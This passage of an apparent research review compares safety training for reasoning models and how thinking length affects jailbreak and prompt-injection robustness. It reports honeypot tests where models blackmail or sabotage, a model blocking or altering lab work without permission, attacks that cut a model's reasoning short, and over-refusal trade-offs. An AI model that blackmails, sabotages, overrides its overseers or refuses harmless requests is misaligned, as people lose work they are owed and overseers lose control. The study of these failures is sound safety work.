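The first term is the divergence added by accepting only safe answers, and it is the same whoever writes them. If the model answers safely one time in five, this term is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The second term is zero when the targets are the model's own safe answers and positive when a teacher's answers differ from them. Steering also shifts the model's wording, which adds further divergence on harmful prompts. Self-written data are therefore closer to the original model only if the teacher's answers add more divergence, averaged over all prompts, than steering does. Closeness also has drawbacks as well as benefits when the original model is unsafe, and Lee and colleagues say that the divergence alone does not determine how the trained model performs.

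They measure familiarity through perplexity, computed with the student as it was before training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σₜ log p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the student would have predicted every token with certainty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity was 1.55 on the ThinkSafe data, which the student wrote itself, and 7.35 on the STAR-1 data. The student therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 65 per cent in ThinkSafe and about 14 per cent in STAR-1. The average STAR-1 token initially contributes about 4.6 times as much to the training loss as the average ThinkSafe token.

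Matching token counts would not correct for this difference, and much of it is probably stylistic. On HarmBench, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers 28.7 per cent of the time after ThinkSafe and 37.4 per cent after STAR-1, so the higher loss on STAR-1 did not produce a safer model. Perplexity is only a rough measure, however, because repetitive text scores low whoever wrote it, and the ThinkSafe responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours tokens that already have high probability under the model.

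Lee and colleagues ran exchange experiments to test how much it matters which model writes the safety data. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote data under the same steering instruction, and each was then trained on the other's. The R1 model's safety average improved by 14.3 points on Qwen's data and by 8.0 on its own. In a larger pair, R1-Distill-7B improved by 25.3 points on data from Qwen3-8B and by 14.3 on its own. In both pairs, Qwen was the safer model before training, and its data nearly doubled the gain. Both datasets contained rationales and used the same steering, so the comparison largely isolates the teacher confound.

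Reasoning ability, by contrast, fell in every exchange. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on its reasoning average after training on the R1 model's text, although the two models are about the same size. Training on another model's rationales can thus improve the student's judgement about harm while damaging its other abilities, which an experiment that reports only attack success would not detect.

Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the student's own family and concluded that they did not consistently improve the balance between safety and reasoning. They measured this balance as the ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain, which can't show whether a larger teacher makes a student safer. Trained on its own text, R1-Distill-1.5B gained 3.5 points in reasoning and 8.0 in safety, a ratio of 0.44. A teacher that gave the same reasoning gain and twice the safety gain would lower the ratio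 to 0.22 and look worse.

### Unequal budgets in one comparison

Lee and colleagues ran each rival method with the settings from its original paper. This is a common way to keep a comparison fair, but it also gives every method a different budget. The table lists each method's number of weight updates at the study's batch size of 8 and its safety average on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What the model learns to write | Examples | Passes | Weight updates | Safety average |
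|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.6 |
| SafePath | A one-sentence safety cue that opens the reasoning | 400 | 4 | 200 | 20.7 |
| DirectRefusal | A fixed thinking text and a refusal | 1,000 | 5 | 625 | 23.0 |
| STAR-1 | A teacher's rationales | 1,000 | 5 | 625 | 15.4 |
| SafeChain | A teacher's rationales | 40,000 | 3 | 15,000 | 29.4 |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own rationales | Varies with the filter | 3 | Varies | 4.5 |

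ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, and the filter removed less than 1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's responses. If it used all of SafeChain's prompts, it had about 40,000 examples and 24 times as many weight updates as STAR-1 or DirectRefusal. The extra training could explain much of its lead over those two.

Retraining SafePath on ThinkSafe's prompts improved its safety average from 20.7 to 11.5, so more than half of its 16-point gap to ThinkSafe came from the difference in data. The remaining 7 points are a better estimate of ThinkSafe's advantage, although SafePath still supervises only a few tokens per harmful prompt. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 were not retrained on these prompts. The missing DirectRefusal run matters for refusal-only training because a model trained on 40,000 refusals would have been one of the larger row-matched baselines available.

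SafeChain had the same source of prompts and number of passes as ThinkSafe but did worst of all. After training on it, Qwen3-4B answered 41.2 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts harmfully, up from 8.3 per cent. Having a teacher write the responses may not be the only reason, since SafeChain's teacher was not instructed to refuse.

Writing all the data before training starts also has a drawback, because the text becomes less typical of the model's output as the model changes. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B with a method in which the model generates new responses throughout training and a frozen, steered copy corrects them token by token. Average safety scores were nearly equal, at 29.7 for ThinkSafe and 28.9 for the continuous method, which scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning. The continuous method took 37.2 hours to train, while ThinkSafe took about three hours including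 data generation.

### Seven teachers and six students

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, published in April 2026, gives reason to doubt that stronger teachers simply pass on more safety, so noting a teacher's size may not be enough to correct for its effect. In this study, seven open reasoning models wrote policy-based rationales for six smaller models that did not reason before, whereas OpenAI's original method had a reasoning model write data for itself. All the teachers answered prompts from the same pool of about 41,000, and Llama-Guard-3 filtered the results. On the training prompts, the larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers.

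The students did not follow that order. The table gives three students' attack success rates on WildJailbreak and one student's score on GSM8K, all as percentages.

| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-14B, attack success | Qwen2.5-14B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 18.7 | 24.8 | 35.4 | Not given |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 44.2 |
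| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.4 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 77.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.1 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 84.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 87.1 |
| R1-Distill-70B | 47.3 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 84.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 67.8 |

The 14B student was safest with a teacher smaller than itself. Rationales from the 70B teacher more than doubled the attack success rate on the 1B Llama model, and only one of the seven teachers made that model safer on this test. Model family doesn't explain the pattern either, since the best and worst teachers for the small Llama model both descend from Llama models. A study with only one teacher could have found that rationales help a great deal or that they do harm. Small teachers did consistently lower general ability. In the arithmetic column, the 14B student's score with the weakest teacher was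 about half its score with the 32B teacher.

The researchers at the University of Maryland also asked where the students' remaining unsafe answers come from. They drew eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many students that failed on one attempt answered safely on most of the others. When they compared each student with its original version before training, unsafe answers were closer than safe ones to what the original model would have written, measured by KL divergence per token and by the similarity of the two models' internal states at the last token. In their account, the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning but keeps some of its old behaviour.

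They used this to pick the one of the eight answers whose internal state least resembled the original model's. Compared with using a single answer, this cut attack success by 31 per cent on WildJailbreak and 35 per cent on StrongREJECT, averaged over teachers and students. The gain persisted after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Unlike Wang and colleagues' best-of-N test, the selection needs no outside judge of safety. But the selection also lowered arithmetic scores by 8 per cent and general knowledge scores by 11 per cent. An answer can differ from the original model's usual answers because it is a refusal or because it is confused. The study's two ability tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they would not show extra refusals of such requests.

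One pair of samples in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* illustrates the inherited behaviour. A user asks how a mad scientist in a novel might make a virus like the one behind Covid-19 deadlier. In one sample, the trained 1.5B student mentions the risk to public health and declines. In the other, it works through the request step by step and checks a policy before answering, as it had learned to do. But it checks the policy on harassment and hate speech, which is the wrong one for this request, finds nothing hateful, and decides to help.

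## Three million tokens against eighty-five million at Anthropic

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets meant to stop it from blackmailing or sabotaging people. The smallest dataset, three million tokens of ethical advice, did far better than 30 million tokens of plain good behaviour and matched 85 million tokens of good behaviour with reasons attached. The headline ratio of 28 to 1 therefore compares two datasets that both contain reasons.

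### A test of misconduct by agents

The test uses scenarios called honeypots, which place the model in a fictional workplace, give it a goal, and offer it a wrongful way to reach that goal. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him. In the other two scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues average the three misconduct rates, and Sonnet 4's average was 22 per cent before the extra training.

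This test doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because no user asks for anything harmful or disguises a request. The model chooses the misconduct itself. A model could score zero here and still explain how to make a weapon to someone who asks as part of a story. Like the earlier experiments, the test does measure whether training carries over to situations that the training data didn't contain. Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss whether any of their datasets made the model refuse more harmless requests.

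Both models in the experiments, Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished pre-training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have read about them, but newer models may have. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario a handful of times each on four recent models, and none of them took the harmful action. A perfect score on the old scenarios also doesn't rule out other misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI laboratory whose agent objects to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained after adopting the new methods, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

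### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues began by training directly on scenarios like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios, the model responded, and a judge model removed the transcripts containing misconduct. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then added an instruction to the system prompt when generating responses and removed it before training, as OpenAI did with its policy text. The instruction that worked best asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The judge filtered these transcripts too. The new responses were more likely to reason about ethics and values, whereas the earlier ones often ignored the chance to misbehave.

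| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses that reason about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The good-behaviour set and the smaller reasoned set have nearly the same number of tokens, but training on the reasoned set left a fifth as much misconduct. This is the study's most direct evidence that reasons matter more than volume. Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off for all the datasets, so the reasons are in the visible responses and the model did not learn a separate reasoning stage from this data.

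Filtering could have left each dataset with a different number of transcripts. To check whether this affected the results, Kutasov and colleagues cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, repeated a subset of the measurements and found similar results. They don't say which measurements they repeated or give the figures. The check equalises the number of transcripts but not the length of the responses, and a model that weighs its obligations will probably write more than one that just does its task.

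The good-behaviour set also contained reasons. In a published excerpt, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because that would "compromise my integrity" and create unpredictable risks. In the excerpt from the reasoned set, an AI lists its obligations, notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and decides to raise its objection through proper channels. The comparison is therefore between less and more reasoning, and neither set is refusal-only. If anything, this makes the gap between 15 and 3 per cent stronger evidence that reasons help.

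Another difference between the two sets weakens that evidence. The good-behaviour transcripts were the model's own ordinary responses with the bad ones removed, so they contained little for it to learn. If the model behaved on the training scenarios as it did on the test, about 78 per cent of its responses passed the filter, and by Lee and colleagues' formula the data diverged from the model by only 0.25 per transcript. Even perfect training could then lower the loss per transcript by only that amount, however many tokens each contained. The instruction moved the responses further from what the model would write unprompted, which gives the model more to learn whether or not the new text consists of reasons.

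Results with another of the instructions, which tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, support the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues put it in the prompt before well-behaved responses during training and report a larger fall in misconduct. The instruction adds no reasons to the responses, but it makes good behaviour less expected, so training has to change the model more.

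The researchers also chose the best of several instructions by its score on the test, which makes the 3 per cent result slightly optimistic, but this can't explain a 12-point gap. Anthropic's shorter web account, *Teaching Claude why*, describes the reasoned responses as rewritten versions of the originals. The longer account describes fresh responses produced under a new instruction. A rewrite could keep the model's actions fixed and change only the reasons, whereas fresh responses can also differ in length, tone and what the model does.

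### Three million tokens of advice

In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and they ask the model what to do. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold, explains who should take part in the decision, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. The model is never given a goal of its own or a chance to blackmail anyone.

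Kutasov and colleagues report that 3 million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as the 85-million-token honeypot set. Compared with the 30 million tokens of good behaviour alone, the advice had a tenth of the text and left about a fifteenth as much misconduct. It almost certainly had fewer examples too, and so fewer weight updates at the same batch size and number of passes. Extra text, extra examples and longer training therefore can't explain its better result. The study has no larger set of plain good behaviour, but the small divergence calculated above suggests that tripling the 30 million tokens would have helped little.

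The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which neither dataset imitated. It did better than the models trained on about 30 million and about 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on honeypots had reduced misconduct in the honeypots but had not improved these held-out scores. Both kinds of data contained reasons, so this result is evidence that the variety or quality of the advice helped, more than evidence that including reasons did.

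Anthropic has separate evidence that variety helps when the reasons stay the same. In one reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but varied the system prompts more and added definitions of tools the model never needed. Misconduct in the honeypots fell faster, and the difference was small but significant. The advice set covered copyright disputes, power grids and many other subjects, while the honeypots all followed the same plot. The advice set's breadth probably accounts for some of the 28-fold reduction in tokens.

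### Whether the counts include prompts

Kutasov and colleagues don't state whether their token counts cover whole transcripts or only the responses that the model learned to write. This affects the ratio because honeypots need long prompts full of emails and background. The good-behaviour set averages 3,000 tokens per transcript, and much of that could be prompt. The power grid transcript, which they picked at random, has roughly 290 words of prompt and 570 of response, or about 380 and 750 tokens.

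If the counts include prompts, and responses make up a third of the honeypot text and two-thirds of the advice text, then the large honeypot set has 28 million supervised tokens and the advice set has 2 million, which lowers the ratio from 28 to 14. The two sets would have equal numbers of supervised tokens only if the average honeypot response were about 70 tokens long, and the published excerpts alone are longer than that. The advice set was therefore much smaller under either way of counting, though the exact factor is uncertain.

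If the power grid transcript is typical in length, the 3-million-token advice set would contain about 2,700 transcripts, or 4,000 if the token count covers only responses. The set would then have been too small to cut to 8,000, so the 8,000-transcript repeat would have covered only the honeypot sets.

### The final rewrite

To write the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a user's question, answered it, and revised the question to sound more like a real person's. It then answered again with a prompt that encouraged responses in line with *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it intends for its models. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the whole response to follow it more closely.

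Kutasov and colleagues removed two of these passes, one at a time. Misconduct was 2 per cent without the question revision, which is within the error bars of the full pipeline, and 19 per cent without the final rewrite. They credit the rewrite with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1 per cent for the full pipeline.

The unrevised advice did little better than no extra training, at 19 against 22 per cent, and slightly worse than the good-behaviour honeypots. It answered the same questions as the revised advice and had the same writer, which had already been told to follow the constitution. Training on advice about dilemmas is therefore not enough by itself, and a model does not seem to learn much from its own ordinary explanations. This also fits the divergence argument, since the unrevised answers were closer to what Sonnet 4 would have said anyway.

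In this ablation, a stronger teacher, the usual confound, can't be the cause, because Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and trained on it. Teacher effort could be, because the rewritten responses had a second draft and the text of the constitution behind them, and the responses in the honeypot sets had neither. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, but it may equally have changed the recommendations, tone or length. Kutasov and colleagues did not test a rewrite that improved the advice without adding reasons, or one made without the constitution in view. Either test would have helped narrow down the cause.

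Counting discarded drafts does not close the gap between the datasets. Each finished transcript required two versions of the question and three of the answer. At the lengths in the power grid example, that is about 3,000 tokens written for every 1,100 kept, so writing the advice set took around 8 million tokens, excluding Claude's review notes. This is still about a tenth of the larger honeypot set, even before including that set's discarded drafts.

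### Hundreds of millions of tokens of documents

The amount of data did matter in another part of the study. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, followed by a small amount of generic chat data. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 per cent, and the rate kept falling up to 350 million tokens. A mixture that emphasised fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut it from 65 to 19 per cent. The smaller document sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so they differed slightly in content as well as size.

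These figures aren't directly comparable with the advice set's 1 per cent, because the document experiments started from a less fully trained model with a much higher rate of misconduct and measured only blackmail. The figures do show that the saving in tokens is specific to a particular kind of data, and that teaching values through documents took a great deal of text.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the gains last. They gave the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness to a smaller, Haiku-class model at four stages of preparation, three of which included constitutional documents. The better-prepared versions kept their lead throughout. In *Teaching Claude Why*, at least, later training did not erase the early difference between datasets, though it might in the test of deliberative alignment proposed earlier.

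### Later tests with matched data

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, adapted Anthropic's pipeline and added the control it lacked. Claude Opus 5 wrote two sets of advice transcripts and stories, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. One set was based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. The pipelines were otherwise nearly identical, so the sets matched in writer, format and volume. They used each set to train small add-ons for open models, mainly Qwen3.5-4B, and tested the resulting models on jailbreaks, which Kutasov and colleagues had not done.

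The constitution add-ons raised the model's rate of resisting adaptive multi-turn attacks by about 15 points, although their training data contained no harmful requests. The careful-work add-ons made the model easier to break with single-turn attacks. Subtracting them from the constitution add-ons doubled the gain on multi-turn attacks to about 30 points, but refusals of harmless requests also rose by 10 to 18 points. So 45 million tokens of careful, well-written text by a very strong model gave no protection, and the gain came from the content. However, the experiment isolates the effect of content about values, not the effect of giving reasons, since nothing suggests that the handbook documents lacked reasons.

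De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of the reasons themselves using a toy behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other kinds of question. After training on the plain examples, it did so 10.3 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence to the start of the same worked answers, saying that the model always boxes its final answer, raised this to 94.5 per cent.

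De la Fuente and Conmy also replaced that opening sentence with filler. A neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set of problems gave 62.5 per cent, and other fillers gave between 21.5 and 44.5 per cent. One irrelevant sentence therefore recovered up to three-fifths of the gain. They can't explain this, but suspect that the most effective filler prompts the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. The "reason" in this experiment is also only a statement of the rule, with no argument for it.

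Their experiment on animal welfare uses real reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,500 answers that recommend, for example, moving a harmless spider outdoors because it may be able to suffer. It then rewrote them with the same recommendations but practical reasons, such as avoiding a mess. Models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions than those trained on the practical ones. The two sets matched in prompts, rows and recommendations, and their answers were similar in detail, which makes this a cleaner control than anything in Anthropic's study. But the welfare answers had taught the model to express concern, which is what the score measures.

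There is also evidence that reasons add little. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open reasoning model on constitutions that gave the same rules with different justifications or none, and found little difference in misalignment, honesty or ability.

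## Thinking time at test

A model trained on rationales also thinks before answering at test time, which might make it safer even if its training data taught it nothing about harm. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and vary only how much it writes before answering. OpenAI found that longer thinking made its o1 models harder to attack. Studies of open models found little benefit on harmful requests, and several found that thinking made the models less safe. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks, the models and how each study defined "less thinking".

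### Longer thinking in the o1 models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much reasoning OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did before answering. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. For most tasks, they measured the attack success rate at many combinations of thinking compute and attacker effort (attempts, prompt tokens or optimisation steps).

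Many of the tasks were artificial, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one group, the model was told to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker wrote that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but at any fixed level of effort the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more thinking. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model read to answer a factual question.

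When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, attack success first rose with a little more thinking and then declined. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model with very little compute can't carry out the attacker's instruction, which requires solving the problem and then multiplying. Someone who tested only short thinking times on this task would have concluded that more thinking makes the attack more likely to succeed.

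More thinking time had mixed effects on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each request on the worst tenth of the responses. Safety on this measure rose almost steadily with thinking time. They then gave an automated attacker up to 25 attempts to reword the requests freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and left a general question that OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request. More thinking also didn't help when the attacker put the requests in the past tense, and the attacker's success rate reached 25 per cent. The researchers read the samples and judged the task ambiguous. The Past Tense test that Wang and colleagues used has a similar problem, because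 their judge also sees the original request.

Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level and tried each one at the other four.

| Thinking level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
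| Attacks from other levels that succeeded (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, and the three levels in between differed little. The last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the level 1 tests used only attacks that had succeeded with longer thinking, while the level 5 tests used only attacks that had succeeded with shorter thinking.

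The experiment isolates thinking time well, but only in o1 models that had already learned the relevant policies in safety training. Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra thinking helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but doesn't supply the rule, so a refusal-trained model given the same extra time might gain less. The curves also count only successful attacks, so they don't show whether longer thinking made the models refuse more harmless requests.

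Attackers can also make a model think less. The researchers found a prompt that does this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can watch for this kind of attack because the model's reasoning will be unusually short.

### Budget forcing in open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers set the length of the reasoning to budgets between 100 and 16,000 tokens, using a method called budget forcing. If the model is still thinking when it reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking section and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to respond. If the model would otherwise stop sooner, the software replaces the marker with "Wait," so the model continues.

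Longer reasoning helped against two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a document. QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 35 per cent of hidden instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75 per cent with 16,000. In prompt extraction, an attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. QwQ-32B's success at keeping the secret rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, where Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent at every budget.

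Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit instructions in the prompts, such as an order not to follow any instruction in the data. Longer reasoning gives the model more chance to notice and obey that order. A harmful request comes with no such order, and whether to refuse it may be a matter of judgement. This explanation agrees with OpenAI's result that thinking helped most where the rule was clear.

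These scores cover only the final answer. When the researchers scored the reasoning itself, longer reasoning was worse on all three tests. The share of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning that resisted prompt injection fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models lost between 20 and 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability that a text of L tokens contains at least one harmful token satisfies

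Pr(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, the bound is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. Real risk is spread less evenly across tokens, because a model that has just written that it will refuse is unlikely to write out instructions in the next sentence. The bound explains why exposure grows with length but doesn't predict by how much.

A prompt injection that affects only the model's reasoning usually achieves nothing, but a secret or a set of dangerous instructions is just as useful to an attacker who can read it there. Hiding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the model can call outside tools while it thinks. In a simulation of such tools, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as its thinking budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

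Comparisons of training methods should take into account whether users will see the reasoning. A refusal-trained model that writes only a one-line refusal has no reasoning to leak, so if the developer plans to show the model's thinking, a study that scores only final answers favours the rationale-trained model. Like any forced length, budget forcing also makes a model work in an unfamiliar way, whether it is interrupted after 100 tokens or pushed on by repeated "Wait" prompts. Wu and colleagues did not test spending the same budget on several answers in parallel, which Wang and colleagues did with their refusal-trained models.

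### What the model has settled before it thinks

Longer thinking can add little if the model has effectively decided before it starts. The Princeton paper *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones.

The researchers first trained a probe for each model, as Yin and colleagues did to choose training examples. Each probe's input is the model's internal state at the first thinking token, reduced to the 100 directions in which it varies most. They tested each probe only on prompts it had not been trained on. They scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a random refused prompt a higher refusal score than a random answered one. Guessing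 gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A second classifier, which received only the first word the model wrote, did little better than guessing. The first word therefore carries little of this information, which is in the internal state the model reached while reading the prompt. Probes at earlier positions found only a weak signal until the last few tokens of the input.

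Accurate predictions from the probe do not prove that the thinking has no effect on the outcome. When the researchers turned the probe's scores into yes-or-no predictions, these were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, averaged over refusals and answers. Some prompts are also so plainly harmful that even a model that deliberated carefully would refuse, as the probe predicted.

The next experiment tested more directly whether later thinking changes the outcome. The researchers sampled eight thinking texts for each prompt, cut each one off at 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its length, and drew eight final responses from each cut-off point. If q is the share of the eight responses that are refusals, then

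continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the thinking texts

The value is 0 if all eight responses agree and 0.75 if six refuse and two comply. If every response were a coin flip, the expected value with eight samples would be 0.875. After 20 per cent of the thinking, the measured values were below 0.2 for every model, and they fell further at later cuts. A value of 0.2 would arise, for instance, if the outcome were still a coin flip for about a quarter of the cut-off texts and already settled for the rest.

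This measure compares only responses that share the same opening. If two thinking texts for one prompt diverged within their first fifth, one towards refusal and one towards compliance, the variance would still be close to zero. A fifth of a 1,000-token text is also 200 tokens, longer than the short rationales that worked well in the Tsinghua study. The result is therefore stronger evidence against long thinking than against thinking in general.

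The researchers also tested the models with thinking switched off. They drew 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled the prompt in each condition by the majority. Between 70 and 97 per cent of prompts had the same label with and without thinking. Where thinking did change the label, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 answered more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model consistently improved on both harm and over-refusal, although Phi-4 was a mild exception under a more lenient count that included small shifts. Forcing the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped changed little.

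Thinking text often looks more deliberative than it is. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in a sample as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the thinking texts switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it, and found no significant difference in 71 to 92 per cent of cases. When a switch did have an effect, it almost always moved the answers towards the new stance.

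### What safety training changed

The Princeton researchers also gave the four models several kinds of safety training. The table covers three of the models and two methods described earlier. STAR-1 uses rationales written by a teacher, and ThinkSafe uses rationales written by the model itself. All figures are percentages. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused.

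| Model | Safety training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 86.9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None added | 47.3 | 38.5 | 14.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | STAR-1 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | ThinkSafe | 40.8 | 40.8 | 18.4 |
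| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 26.5 | 44.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |

None of these methods lowered both kinds of error on any of the three models. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly moves a model along the trade-off between harm and over-refusal. The gap widened for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, so the training may have taught them something about harm. But a model that used to answer nearly everything can also widen its gap by refusing more often, without getting better at recognizing harm. STAR-1 raised the share of harmful prompts that GPT-OSS-20B answered from a quarter to almost three-quarters.

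The Princeton team's over-refusal figures for ThinkSafe are far worse than those of Lee and colleagues, who found that a trained Qwen3-4B refused only 2.8 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. The Princeton team used harder harmless prompts. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B refused 6.4 per cent of one set, OR-Bench, compared with 1.1 per cent of XSTest. The team also trained for one pass through the data instead of three. Several earlier comparisons tested over-refusal only on XSTest, which may likewise make their rationale-trained models look well behaved.

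Training affected the thinking as well as the answers. After training on the model's own text, as in ThinkSafe, the probe worked as well as before and the thinking switched sides less often. After training on outside text, as in STAR-1, the probe's AUROC dropped by 0.11, while the number of switches that affected the answer stayed about the same. The weaker early signal could mean that these models decide later, during the thinking, or only that they are less consistent. Neither kind of training reliably increased the thinking's effect on the answer.

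### Thinking on and thinking off

Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes with identical weights. Two studies counted unsafe answers in each mode. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the smaller models, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* tested the larger ones on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Study | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) |
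|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | *Evaluation and Restoration* | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | *Evaluation and Restoration* | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | *Evaluation and Restoration* | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | *Evaluation and Restoration* | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9 | 41.5 |

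Thinking raised the rate in every row, though the increase for the 8B model in the first study was not quite statistically significant. The increase was larger, 5 to 13 points, when the researchers also counted unsafe material in the reasoning.

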